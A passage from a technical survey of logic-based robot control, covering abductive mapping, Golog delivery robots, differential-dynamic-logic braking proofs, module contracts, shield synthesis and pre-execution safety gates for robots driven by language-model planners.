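It did this by abduction, which means inferring something that would explain an observation. Shanahan states the task as an entailment:

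B ∧ E ∧ N ∧ M ⊨ Ψ

B contains general axioms about action, change, space and shape. E relates objects and movements to sensor data, and N describes how the robot has moved. Ψ records what its sensors detected. Given these, the program must find M, a map of objects that makes the entailment true.

In one of Shanahan's examples, a wall runs east to west 100 units north of the origin. The robot's body has a radius of 10 units, so it touches the wall when its centre has gone 90 units north. If it sets off north at time 0 and moves one unit of distance per unit of time, the axioms imply a bump at time 90. Abduction works backwards from the observed bump at time 90 to a possible explanation, a wall 100 units to the north.

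Shanahan points out that a robot may sense only a small part of an object's surface and be unable to tell how large the object is. Many maps will then explain the same data. For example, a wall and a small box in the same place would both explain it, and a robot that hypothesises a box may run into the rest of the wall when it tries to go around.

Shanahan's axioms also use circumscription, which makes space empty by default and rules out events that are not in the record. Suppose the robot starts facing north, turns 90 degrees clockwise at time 10 and turns 180 degrees at time 20. The axioms then entail that it faces east from time 10 to time 20 and west afterwards. If somebody kicks the robot at time 15, this conclusion is false, and the robot will put later obstacles in the wrong places on its map. Adding the kick to the record would correct the conclusion, but the robot would have to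 detect the kick first.

The prover in this design depended on collisions for its data and was not designed to prevent them. A good map might help the robot avoid hitting the same wall twice, but the program could infer that a wall was there only after the robot had hit it once.

Shanahan proved theorems about his axioms. One gives the robot's exact location throughout a short journey, assuming perfect motors. He treats noise separately, as a kind of nondeterminism in which an action may have any of several outcomes. Theorems like these confirm that the axioms predict what a designer would expect, but they do not state a condition that every action of the controller preserves. Shanahan claims the more modest benefit that researchers can explain a robot's success or failure in terms of correct reasoning and correct representation.

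A later project at Imperial College London, which David Randell described in the panel discussion by Shapiro and colleagues, used very small robots called Kheperas. They drove around a model office while connected by cable to networked PCs. The robots could find a route from one room to another, and plan a new one if they found a door closed. They could also build a logical model of how the rooms were connected. The planner used abduction. It searched for a series of actions that would explain the goal being true, much as the mapping program searched for objects that would explain a bump.

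The planner computed entirely by resolution on logical sentences, which makes the Kheperas a purer example of theorem proving than many robots that did more. Randell concedes that what they could do was "arguably not impressive" as robotics and says that the interest lay in how they did it. The project showed that a robot could carry out the prover's two tasks, planning routes and building maps, by resolution. This is again a result about feasibility rather than safety, because a plan through an open doorway does not by itself keep the robot from hitting the door frame.

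Route planning also gives a prover more time. Randell suggests that a robot might stop a search after, say, five seconds, treat the answer as unknown and move somewhere else to gather information. That would be reasonable when the robot is deciding which door to try, but too slow when it is about to hit a wall. Some people doubted that the method would scale even with relaxed deadlines. In a published discussion of Shanahan's *A Logical Account of the Common Sense Informatic Situation for a Mobile Robot*, Paulo Eduardo Santos pointed out that a form of logical abduction is NP-hard, which means that every known method that solves all cases has a worst-case time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. He asked whether the framework could still be applied in robotics.

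### Golog and the mail robot

The largest family of logical robots used Golog, a language from the field of cognitive robotics. *Cognitive Robotics*, by Levesque and Lakemeyer, defines the field as the study of the knowledge representation and reasoning problems that an autonomous robot faces. A Golog programmer writes an outline of what the robot should do and may leave some choices open. The interpreter uses axioms about actions to find a way to carry out the outline. The more choices the programmer leaves open, the more the interpreter has to search.

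Lespérance, Tam and Jenkin, in *Reactivity in a Logic-Based Robot Programming Framework*, used ConGolog, an extension that adds concurrent processes and interrupts, for a mail-delivery robot. They argue that being reactive involves more than reacting quickly. When a person walks towards the robot in a corridor, it has to slow down or steer around them at once. When something blocks the corridor completely, it has to reconsider its deliveries, but it can take longer to do so.

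A low-level controller on the robot avoided collisions and followed straight paths. A separate navigation program planned routes, and the ConGolog program decided where to go next. If the navigation program could not get the robot past an obstacle, it reported that the robot was stuck. The ConGolog program then abandoned the trip and took one point of credit from the customer whose mailbox the robot had failed to reach. Customers started with three points, and the robot stopped serving anyone who ran out. The ConGolog program chose the next customer first by the priority of the orders and then by remaining credit.

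The ConGolog program could affect safety in one way. It could put the robot into a state called Frozen, which turned collision avoidance off and held the robot still so that people could reach into its mail bins. Driving away with collision avoidance off would be dangerous. The axioms prevent this because the only action that starts a journey requires the robot to be in the Idle state, where collision avoidance is on, so the program must reset a Frozen robot to Idle before it can set off. By induction, the robot in the model never starts a journey with collision avoidance off.

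This is a small example of an invariant that follows from a robot's axioms and that an engineer can check before the robot moves. Lespérance and colleagues did not present it as a safety proof. On the real robot, the invariant would depend on the reset command actually turning collision avoidance back on, and it doesn't cover how well collision avoidance works.

The researchers tested the program on an RWI B12 robot that used sonar to detect obstacles missing from its map. The tests confirmed that the program could handle navigation failures and interrupt a delivery for a more urgent one, although the robot only simulated picking up and dropping off the mail. The researchers did not count collisions or prove an invariant about them. The interpreter required axioms written as Prolog clauses, so these tests provide less evidence than LiSA's about provers for full first-order logic.

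Two other groups divided the work in the same way on RWI B21 robots. Henrik Grosskreutz's robot in Aachen carried letters and coffee, and used beeSoft, a control system already used on robots that guided museum visitors, to avoid collisions. Mikhail Soutchanski's group in Toronto used Golog to schedule office deliveries, and used software from the University of Bonn and Carnegie Mellon University to avoid obstacles. When unexpected obstacles delayed the Toronto robot, the Golog program computed a new schedule, which showed that logical reasoning could repair a plan during execution.

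### Should the prover avoid the obstacles?

Grosskreutz gave the clearest argument against LiSA's approach. A laser range finder or camera produces too much information for a reasoning program to handle, so specialised programs have to reduce it first. Since those programs already process the data, they can also avoid collisions, and he thought specialised non-logical methods were better at this. He also wanted the high-level controller to attempt only simple deductions so the robot could act in a reasonable time.

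Stuart Shapiro's group reached a similar conclusion with the same model of robot that Amir used. Their Nomad 200 took instructions in English, and its logical reasoning system handled conversation and decided what to do. Shapiro and colleagues report that the robot avoided objects using its sonar and bumpers, without any reasoning. Because actions can fail, the system waited to perceive an action's effects before recording them as true. By contrast, one of LiSA's fixed axioms is that moving to a place results in being there, which is false if the wheels slip or a door is closed. LiSA's sensors updated its position in each cycle and could correct the mistake, but only after the robot had moved.

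Amir drew the opposite lesson from his robot. He found that having a body increased the need for reasoning, because a designer can treat each new ability as another reasoning module. For example, a robot that follows another robot has to infer where the leader went when it disappeared around a corner. A similar argument applies to collision avoidance. If an operator tells a LiSA-style robot that glass doors are obstacles, that fact can affect its steering immediately. The same axiom in the mail robot's ConGolog program might change a delivery, but the low-level controller would still depend on what the sonar detected.

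Because of that flexibility, a safety proof has to cover all the facts that might reach the steering layer. A fixed low-level controller is easier to analyse because nobody can change its rules by sending it a logical sentence. If it works, the robot can have a mistaken delivery plan without hitting anyone. Grosskreutz's division is therefore more attractive for safety alone, but a proof about the logical program then adds very little support to the claim that the robot avoids collisions.

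The experiments do not establish that the controllers were safe, because showing that a robot works is much easier than showing that it rarely fails. Suppose a robot drives for 100 hours without a collision. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three per 100 hours. At that rate, a robot that drives eight hours a day would hit something roughly every four days. An office robot must collide far less often than that, and a few successful demonstrations cannot show that it does.

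Other formal methods have since been used for the job that LiSA gave to its provers. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) report that a real robot planned several steps ahead and avoided obstacles in real time by model checking, which systematically explores the possible states of a model to check whether a property holds. Like LiSA, their system reasons formally about obstacles while the robot is driving, but it searches through states rather than for proofs.

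## The case for proving in advance and only checking at run time

LiSA's provers had to find each proof before the robot could act on it. A designer can instead do the difficult proof before the robot moves and leave only a small calculation for each control cycle. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed an early version of this idea, called situated automata, in the 1980s. The designer describes the robot's task and surroundings in a logical language, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit. The circuit computes each output from the current inputs and some stored bits in a fixed amount of time, without storing formulas or searching for proofs.

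The designer still uses logic to say what the circuit's signals mean. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's account, a wire carries the information that the path is blocked if the path is blocked whenever the wire is on. The designer can prove this once, from assumptions about the sonar and the room. In the box example, the circuit might be a single gate that turns on the stop command when any sonar reads less than half a metre.

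Compiling the rules does not make them safe, and this gate, like the box axioms, leaves out braking distance. Somebody has to prove that the rules prevent collisions, and that proof must cover the robot's motion as well as its decisions.

### A logic for decisions and motion

Mitsch and colleagues wrote their model of a ground robot in differential dynamic logic, which adds programs to the first-order logic of real numbers. The programs combine ordinary steps, such as setting the acceleration, with differential equations that describe continuous motion. For a program α, the formula [α]G means that G is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩G means that G is true after at least one. The safety theorems have this form:

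F → [α]G

If F is true at the start, G is true in every state the program α can reach. In the simplest theorem, F includes the condition that the robot is at rest, and G is that its distance from the obstacle is greater than zero. The program repeats a control decision followed by a period of motion. The motion can last any time up to ε, the longest possible time between decisions, so the theorem also covers the moments between decisions.

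The controller in this model has three options in every cycle:

- It may always brake at full power.
- If the robot has stopped, it may stay where it is.
- If the obstacle is far enough away, it may accelerate at the maximum rate and choose a new curve within the robot's steering limits.

The model doesn't specify which of these options the controller takes, so the theorem covers every controller that chooses only from them, from one that brakes very readily to one that accelerates whenever the model allows it. The model also lets the obstacle be anywhere, so a proof about one arbitrary obstacle applies to the nearest one. Mitsch and colleagues based the options on the dynamic window algorithm, a standard navigation method that considers the speeds and curves a robot could reach within a short time and discards any that would leave it unable to stop.

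### Deriving the safe distance

The test for acceleration has to leave room for a full cycle of acceleration followed by a complete stop. On a straight line, a robot that starts the cycle at speed v covers a distance of εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Its braking distance at the new speed is:

(v + Aε)² / 2b = v² / 2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Adding the distance it covered during the cycle gives the total:

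v² / 2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The robot must have this much distance before it accelerates. The remaining step is to prove that each option preserves the invariant, distance > v²/2b.

A robot that passes the test and accelerates for up to ε seconds uses no more room than the formula allows, so it still has more than its braking distance left. A robot that brakes for t seconds covers vt − bt²/2, and its braking distance changes as follows:

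(v − bt)² / 2b = v² / 2b − (vt − bt²/2)

While the robot brakes, its braking distance shrinks by exactly the distance it covers, so its margin stays the same. A stationary robot has a braking distance of zero and gets no closer. The invariant therefore holds after every cycle, whatever the controller chooses. A proof of Do(stop, now) does not establish this claim about the controller.

Curves complicate the proof because exact positions on a circular path involve sines and cosines. Mitsch and colleagues avoid calculating these positions by proving that the robot stays inside a square centred on its previous position, with sides twice as long as the distance it has travelled. They use differential invariants, which are conditions they can show to hold throughout the motion by examining its equations without solving them.

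To match the square, the controller measures distance along two fixed axes and takes the larger value. It treats an obstacle one metre along each axis as one metre away, although the straight-line distance is 1.41 metres. This makes the arithmetic simpler, but the robot may brake earlier than it needs to.

The prover KeYmaera completed 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. The researchers had to supply the invariants and simplify some of the arithmetic themselves. When a proof is done in advance, people have time to look for an invariant, even if it takes a week, but they can't help if the prover gets stuck during a control cycle.

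### One inequality per cycle

Once the theorem is proved, the robot only has to substitute its measured speed and distance into the inequality. The values of A, b and ε are fixed, so the software can calculate A/b + 1 and Aε²/2 before the robot sets off. Each test then takes a few multiplications and additions and one comparison. A failed test takes about as long as a successful one, which is not true of a search for a proof. If the test fails, the robot can brake, and the same theorem covers braking.

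The inequality is also useful for designing robots. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, its maximum safe speed is 1.48 metres per second. In a doorway with the frame 25 centimetres away, the limit is 0.61 metres per second. Doubling the braking power raises the doorway limit to 0.85, but doubling the maximum acceleration lowers it to 0.56, because the robot could gain more speed before its next decision.

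The software that chooses the robot's actions does not itself need a safety proof. Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method for turning a verified model into a monitor, which checks at run time that observed behaviour satisfies a stated condition. KeYmaera X, a related prover, does the logical reasoning in advance and produces a formula in ordinary arithmetic. The monitor compares the values before and after each control decision and accepts the decision if it matches one of the model's options. For an acceleration command, it checks that the command is within the robot's limits, that the new curve fits the current speed and that there is enough distance. If a check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. Other monitors can compare the robot's actual motion with the model.

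A designer could put almost any controller behind such a monitor, including a theorem prover. Suppose a false message makes LiSA "brave" and its lowest layer derives a command to move fast towards a wall. The monitor would reject the command once the wall was too close, without checking the axioms or the proof. The robot could still use LiSA's reasoning to choose among safe actions, but its protection from collisions would come from the theorem proved in advance.

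### Moving obstacles, imprecise sensors and weak brakes

If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the safe distance must also include the ground the person can cover before the robot stops. Accelerating for one cycle and then braking to a stop takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, so the controller adds V times this duration to the safe distance, where V is the person's maximum speed.

Mitsch and colleagues then extend the model for moving obstacles in several ways, with a separate theorem for each. The distances below are for the earlier robot, which travels at 1 metre per second with b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.1. The speeds and errors are examples. Each of the last four rows changes one thing from the second row.

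| Situation | Change to the test | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | none | 0.41 m |
| Obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s | add V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) | 1.06 m |
| Robot's position uncertain by 5 cm | add 5 cm | 1.11 m |
| Robot's speed uncertain by 0.1 m/s | use 1.1 m/s as the speed | 1.18 m |
| Brakes may work at half power | halve b | 1.91 m |
| Obstacle needs room to stop too | add its reaction and braking distances | 1.81 m |

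The last row assumes that the person takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. The basic guarantee for moving obstacles requires only that the robot is stationary when a collision happens, so a robot could satisfy it by stopping directly in front of somebody who has no time to avoid hitting it. The stronger theorem behind the last row uses the ⟨α⟩ form to show that the person has at least one way of stopping in time.

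The designer could have prevented the earlier accident on the wet floor by allowing for half-power brakes from the beginning. The robot would then need to be at least 71 centimetres from a stationary box, rather than 41, before accelerating towards it, so it would never be 35 centimetres away at 1 metre per second. But it would have to keep the longer distance on dry floors too, unless somebody could establish that the brakes were working properly.

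An engineer can choose new values for these limits without a new proof, but the limits must actually hold. If V is 1 metre per second and somebody runs at the robot at 3 metres per second, the theorem no longer applies. If the engineer chooses a limit that holds only with a certain probability, the theorem guarantees safety only with some probability.

Another version of the model gives each obstacle its own maximum speed and requires the safe distance to hold "for all" obstacles. This provides much of the benefit of the ∀x rule about boxes without running a first-order prover on the robot. A visitor's suitcase needs no rule of its own, because the robot applies the same inequality to everything its sensors detect.

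The approach also allows some changes while the robot is running. If an operator reports that a glass door is an obstacle, the software can add the door to the obstacles it checks, and the theorem still applies as long as the robot has room to stop when the door is added. A fact that changes the model itself is harder to add. If the robot starts towing a trailer that swings outwards on corners, for example, somebody has to write a new model and prove a new theorem.

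### First-order contracts between software modules

The braking rule is only one part of a robot's software. A program in the Robot Operating System consists of modules called nodes, which send one another messages, and a mistake in one node can invalidate a proof about another. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, deal with this by writing a contract for each node in first-order logic. A contract has an assumption A about the node's inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs:

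A(input) → ◇G(output)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so a node that receives acceptable input must at some point produce acceptable output. If one node feeds another and the first node's guarantee implies the second node's assumption, the two contracts combine into one:

A₁(input₁) → ◇G₂(output₂)

Other rules cover a node that feeds several others, several nodes that feed one, and loops. Engineers still have to verify that each node obeys its contract, but they can use a different method for each, such as model checking for a planner and tests for an image classifier.

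Luckcuck and colleagues applied the method to a simulated rover that inspects 12 locations in a nuclear waste store. The radiation sensor's contract classifies readings below 120 as green, those from 120 up to 250 as orange, and anything higher as red. The decision node assumes that it will receive one of these three colours, and the sensor's guarantee implies this assumption. Combining these contracts with the navigation node's shows that, given a valid position and radiation reading, the decision node's guarantees will eventually hold.

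That conclusion depends on evidence about the nodes, and the evidence for the navigation node came from simulation, which is weaker than a proof. The researchers sent the rover to random locations 47 times, and it stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its goal. They had set the navigation software's tolerance to 25 centimetres and concluded that the node met its contract, but in the worst run the rover stopped 43 centimetres away.

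The decision node's contract has a different problem, because two of its guarantees can conflict. One requires the command "inspect" whenever the rover is at a location it has not inspected. The other requires a command to move to the exit whenever the radiation status is orange or red. The node's assumption allows both conditions to be true at once, and then no single command can satisfy both guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues apply their rules for combining contracts by hand and want to automate this with a first-order prover such as Vampire. A prover could also search for conflicts within a contract. An engineer who finds one at design time can correct the contract, whereas contradictory axioms on a moving robot could let its prover derive any command.

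A program called VANDA turns the contracts' guarantees into monitors, which check the messages between nodes and report violations. These reports help engineers locate a fault, but they may come too late to prevent an accident. Like the requirement that a robot "eventually stops", the contracts set no deadlines, although Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that designers could add time limits later. Until then, engineers can use the contracts to show that the modules fit together, but they still need to calculate braking distance separately.

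### Shield synthesis as a game

Preventing an accident requires a component that can change an unsafe command before the motors execute it. A shield does this, and shield synthesis builds one automatically from a formal specification.

The synthesis program treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the sensor readings, and then the robot chooses an action. The robot wins if the whole infinite sequence of readings and actions satisfies the specification. The program must find a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. If there isn't one, the designer learns before deployment that no strategy can guarantee the specification.

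For example, a robot might have speeds from 0 to 3 and be able to slow down by only one level per round. Its speed must not exceed 1 on slippery ground, and the ground may become slippery in any round. A check of only the current round would allow speed 3 on dry ground. But if the ground is slippery in the next round, the robot can slow only to 2, which breaks the rule. From speed 2 it can always slow to 1 in time, so the winning strategy limits the robot to speed 2 on dry ground.

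The program can work this out by starting with all four speeds and removing any at which some reading would leave the robot without an acceptable action. It repeats this until it finds no more speeds to remove. Here it removes speed 3 and then stops. The remaining condition, that the speed is at most 2, is an invariant with the same purpose as the braking-distance condition. The program finds this invariant itself, whereas Mitsch and colleagues had to supply theirs by hand.

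Ordinary synthesis works with propositions that are simply true or false. Shield synthesis modulo theories also allows statements from a first-order theory, such as "speed ≤ 3". In each round, the program then has to establish a statement of this form:

∀x ∃y R(x, y)

The synthesis program proves that for every possible reading x, there is an action y that satisfies the requirement R. It also constructs a function h, called a Skolem function, that gives such an action h(x) for each reading. LiSA's lowest layer did something closely related when it proved ∃X ∃Y move(X, Y) and returned the values of X and Y. But the synthesis program deals with all readings in advance, so the robot only has to evaluate h.

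Proving in advance cannot work for every first-order theory, because some questions are undecidable. *SafeTap*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, uses bitvectors, strings with a fixed number of bits. There are finitely many of them, so the synthesis problem is decidable, but in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the specification, and more bits increase it further. Their robot has 20 bits of sensor readings and 17 bits of commands, which gives more than a million possible readings and 131,072 possible commands. Synthesis happens before the robot runs, so if it is slow, it can delay the designer but does not endanger the robot.

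### SafeTap's simulated quadruped

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested their shield on a simulated four-legged robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. A large language model translates an instruction such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into the 17-bit command, which specifies gait, speed, direction, posture, and which feet should touch the ground. The shield looks up the command and the sensor readings in a table, then passes the command on or replaces it.

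Example rules limit the robot to speed level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground and forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping when the battery is low. The shield can also track earlier rounds, so a designer can require the robot to stop if it has been slipping for several steps. The language models have no access to the formal rules and cannot bypass the shield.

The researchers used four simulated versions of the robot, including a light indoor model and one for rough terrain. Each went through 120 scenarios of 1,000 control steps, with random changes in terrain, slope and obstacles. In some trials a person gave the instructions, and in others a second language model planned them. In further trials, the planner received explanations of the shield's corrections.

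| Source of instructions | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner without explanations | 560 | 0 |
| Planner with explanations | 356 | 0 |

When a person gave instructions and no shield was running, the robots broke a rule about once every 970 steps, or 19 seconds of simulated time. The explanations helped the planner, but it still proposed many unsafe actions. The shield added an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, about half a per cent of the 20-millisecond control cycle.

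A correctly built shield for a realisable specification must have zero violations, because the specification it enforces also defines what counts as a violation. The trials are therefore a useful test of the software, since a bug could have let a forbidden command through, but they do not show that the rules keep the robot upright. If speed level 3 is too fast for a particular patch of ice, the robot can fall without violating the specification.

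A count of falls would have provided independent evidence. Rodríguez and Sánchez came close to providing one in a separate set of trials with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are". They recorded an average of 26 "instability events" for each version of the robot without the shield, but they give no corresponding figure for the shielded robots. The shield reduced the average speed in these trials by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08, which may be acceptable if it kept the robots upright.

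### Why synthesise only a shield?

The same method could have produced a complete controller that chose actions without a language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against this because a small finite model cannot capture the shape of the terrain, the forces on the robot's feet, outside disturbances and errors in perception. They expected a complete controller to be too cautious, too large to compute, or dependent on a drastically simplified model. Aims such as finding an efficient route or finishing a task quickly are also hard to express as rules about which sequences of events are allowed.

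A shield can use a simpler model because it does not have to make the robot walk well. To stop the robot from galloping on a steep slope, it needs a reading of the slope and the proposed gait, but not the exact force on each foot. The language model or a person can pursue the goals that are hard to formalise. A poor choice may still waste time or send the robot the wrong way, but the shield will keep the robot within the rules as long as the sensor readings and the assumptions about the environment are correct.

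## Does a derived action count as a proven safe action?

In the box example, a robot that approached too fast derived Do(stop, now), braked and still hit the box. All four axioms are true in that situation, so they do not entail "the robot does not hit the box", and no sound prover can derive it from them, however long it searches.

Amir noticed a related puzzle while building LiSA. In the panel discussion by Shapiro and colleagues, he asked whether proving "Move(X,Y)" means that the robot "is going to move" there, that it "should move" there, or something else. He pointed out that logic is used to make assertions about the world, and a command to a robot is not an assertion.

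If Do(stop, now) is a prediction that the robot will stop, the rule that a robot with a blocked path stops is a claim about how this robot behaves. To make the claim true, the software sends the stop command whenever the prover derives Do(stop, now). If the brakes fail, the claim is false, so the prover had a false axiom. If Do(stop, now) instead means that the robot should stop, brake failure does not make it false, because the robot has only failed to do what the designer's rules require. Under either reading, deriving Do(stop, now) does not establish where the robot will be a second later.

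*Theorem Proving for Verification* (Harrison, 2008) distinguishes the actual system, a model of its design, a formal specification, and the actual requirements. A formal proof shows only that the model satisfies the specification. The box axioms can serve as a specification of when to stop or as a model of what the controller does, but not as both. A proof of safety needs a description of the robot and a separate statement of what must not happen to it.

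### The query that a safety proof has to answer

The missing pieces are a model of motion and an invariant. Let d be the distance to the box and v the robot's speed at the start of a control cycle, and suppose that a command sets the acceleration to a, which is negative for braking. After τ seconds, and until the robot stops, its speed and distance are:

v(τ) = v + aτ

d(τ) = d − vτ − aτ²/2

The invariant is that the distance exceeds the braking distance. If Γ stands for the axioms, including the motion equations and the latest sensor facts, the prover has to establish this for the command it is considering:

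Γ ⊨ ∀τ (0 ≤ τ ≤ ε → d(τ) > v(τ)² / 2b)

For the earlier robot, which is moving at 1 metre per second and is 35 centimetres from a box, braking passes this test and accelerating fails it. If the sonar shows only that the box is between 30 and 40 centimetres away, the proof has to hold for every distance in that range. Braking still passes, because the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop and the box is at least 30 centimetres away.

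This query does not contain Do(stop, now). A designer could keep LiSA's rules for choosing a movement and test the chosen movement with the new query, or let the prover search for a movement that passes.

Searching brings a complication. Write Safe(c) for the claim that command c passes the test. LiSA's lowest layer looked for a proof of ∃X ∃Y move(X, Y), so the natural safety query would be ∃c Safe(c), "there is a safe command". But suppose the axioms say that one of two turns is safe without saying which:

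Safe(left) ∨ Safe(right)

These axioms entail ∃c Safe(c) but neither Safe(left) nor Safe(right). A resolution prover that keeps track of its substitutions can return only the answer "left or right", and a robot that picks one may pick wrongly. With full first-order logic, the prover must therefore find a particular command c for which Γ ⊨ Safe(c). Poole's logic programs avoid this problem because they cannot express this kind of "or".

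### Contradictory sonar facts

Asking the right question does not help if the axioms contradict each other. Suppose one sonar supplies Near(box, now) and another supplies ¬Near(box, now). From the first fact it follows that

Near(box, now) ∨ Safe(accelerate)

because an "or" is true whenever one of its alternatives is. The second fact rules out the first alternative, which leaves Safe(accelerate). The same two steps would prove that any other command is safe, or that the moon is a box.

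In practice the robot might never draw these conclusions. PTTP, the prover in LiSA, works backwards from the query. Given the query Do(accelerate, now) and the box axioms, it searches for a rule that could yield that conclusion, finds none and stops without using the sonar facts. But a resolution prover that may combine any two clauses can resolve the two sonar facts with each other, reach the empty clause immediately and count the query as proved. If the query was ∃c Do(c, now), however, this proof contains no value for c, so the software has no command to send to the motors.

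This protection comes from the prover's search strategy, and a single extra rule can remove it. Suppose the designer has also written ∀t (¬Near(box, t) → Do(go, t)). The prover can then derive both "stop" and "go" by short proofs that use only relevant axioms, and the robot does whichever the prover derives first. A contradiction seems much more likely to cause a crash this way than by letting the prover derive some unrelated command.

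It is better to keep such contradictions out of the axioms. The designer can have the software record what each sonar measured, for example Reading(sonar1, 0.4, now) and Reading(sonar2, 3, now), and add a rule that takes the shortest reading as the distance. Different readings then don't contradict each other. The designer can also try to prove before deployment that no combination of readings makes the axioms inconsistent. It would be hard to leave this check to the robot, because no procedure can confirm the consistency of every consistent set of first-order axioms.

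### Moving on a default assumption

LiSA's axioms could also be consistent and still lead to a collision because of a default assumption. Its lowest layer used circumscription to assume that there were no objects besides those it knew about. Suppose such a robot is travelling at two metres per second along a corridor it assumes is empty, and its sonar then detects a box 60 centimetres away. In the next cycle, it no longer follows that the corridor is empty, and the prover derives a command to stop, but the robot needs a metre to stop and hits the box.

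The reasoning contained no mistake, but when the program retracts its conclusion, the robot still has the speed it gained while relying on that conclusion.

A designer can still use defaults to decide where the robot should go, as long as the proof that it can stop doesn't rely on them. If the sonar reliably detects stationary boxes within 60 centimetres and the robot may travel for another 0.1 seconds before braking, it can stop in time at up to about 1.36 metres per second, whatever is further down the corridor.

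### Permitting what is proved safe or blocking what is proved dangerous

A prover can also act as a veto. Some other program proposes a command c, and the robot carries it out unless the prover shows that c is dangerous. Passing this test is only weak evidence that c is safe. A dangerous command may also pass because the axioms don't settle the matter, the prover ran out of time, or the sonar failed to detect an obstacle.

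The opposite design permits a command only if the prover shows that it is safe. The two agree when the prover finds an answer and differ when it doesn't:

| Result of the search | Permit only if proved safe | Block only if proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the command is safe | permitted | permitted |
| Proof that the command is dangerous | blocked | blocked |
| The axioms settle neither | blocked | permitted |
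| The search runs out of time | blocked | permitted |
| The axioms contradict each other | may permit anything | may block anything |

The first design is generally safer, but the last row is an exception. A theorem prover can use a contradiction to prove any command safe, and a robot that waits for such proofs will then carry out the command.

The first design also needs a safe fallback action for when permission is missing. A wheeled robot can brake, if somebody has already proved that braking preserves the invariant, but a drone in flight would fall if it switched off its motors.

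The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a driving system of the first kind, SanDRA, which computes the set of states an action could lead to and allows the action only if the whole set stays within provably safe bounds. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) argues for a similar approach to missing facts in household robots. The paper's system treats an unproved statement as unknown, whereas negation as failure would treat it as false. The system can then ask a person, for instance when it cannot verify that a stove is working. This is practical when a robot is planning a meal, but a robot approaching a wall has no time to ask.

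### Checking one state

To prove that a command is safe, a prover has to cover every state of the world that fits its axioms. Checking a formula in a single, fully described state is much easier. If the description lists three boxes and their distances, checking that every obstacle is more than 41 centimetres away takes three comparisons. If 20 yes-or-no facts are missing, the robot's knowledge may fit about a million states, and the formula has to be true in all of them.

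Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, check formulas in single states. Their system, SafeGate, receives an instruction in ordinary language along with a description of the scene and of the person whom the robot is serving. A large language model lists possible hazards, and the software matches each one to a safety template written by people. Fixed rules then authorise the task, reject it or ask for more information. For an authorised task, the software compiles the templates into a task safety contract, which has three parts:

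- Invariants must be true in every state.
- Guards must be true before a particular kind of action.
- Abort conditions stop the robot as soon as they become true.

For example, if the task is to bring someone hot coffee, the contract might require the cup to stay sealed throughout and the bedroom door to be open before the robot drives through it.

SafeGate first checks the plan against the contract by computing the symbolic states s₀, s₁, …, s_L that the plan's actions should produce and evaluating each condition in them. While the robot is working, a monitor evaluates the conditions again on the latest snapshot of the scene. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects all further actions. Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints, helps with the checking. But if every relevant fact already has a value, even a powerful solver checks only that one state. If the snapshot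 leaves out a child behind the sofa, "no person is within a metre" still evaluates to true, even if the child is closer than that.

"Invariant" also has a weaker meaning here than in the braking proof. A contract's invariants are conditions that should stay true, but nobody has proved that the robot's permitted actions preserve them. The monitor checks them after each action, so if the plan check fails to predict a violation, the monitor detects it only after it happens.

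Such checks still catch many mistakes. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a similar gate blocked 206 actions proposed by four language models over 38 tasks, including attempts to put things into closed containers. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which also evaluates plans along a single predicted sequence of states, limits its claims to deterministic, fully observable problems. Its claims do not cover omissions from the symbolic model or failures of perception or execution.

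SafeGate's own tests mostly concern its decision to authorise a task. It authorises a task by default if no rule requires it to reject the task or ask a question, so a hazard that the language model misses will not stop the robot. The rules require a question when the model flags critical information as missing. On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8 per cent of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, but it asked about only 28.3 per cent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o, used alone as a judge, also authorised no unsafe commands. It asked about 91.3 per cent of the ambiguous commands, but also about nearly half of the safe ones.

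I would expect a lower score on hazards that nobody anticipated, because the researchers compiled both the benchmark and the first set of templates.

SafeGate blocked all of a further 30 simulated tasks, but every one was hazardous, so a gate that rejected everything would have done equally well. For the contracts themselves, Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a real robot.

### A lunar rover that must know before it acts

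Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) deal with missing facts directly in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. They designed, and tested in simulation, a controller for a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A large general-purpose AI model proposes the rover's actions, and the controller decides whether to carry them out.

The controller keeps a knowledge state, κ, which marks each of about 350 propositions as true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial facts and physical measurements can settle a proposition, not the inventory record or the planner's claims. If the rover puts down a crate and its camera can't confirm where the crate ended up, the controller marks the crate's position as undecided again.

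The rule for permitting an action depends on whether the rover could undo it:

- A reversible action may go ahead if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

The rover may reach for a spare part on a guess, because finding the shelf empty wastes only a few seconds. It must get permission from Earth before removing a module from a live power unit, because that permanently damages the connector. Handing over cargo is also irreversible, because the cargo locks into place.

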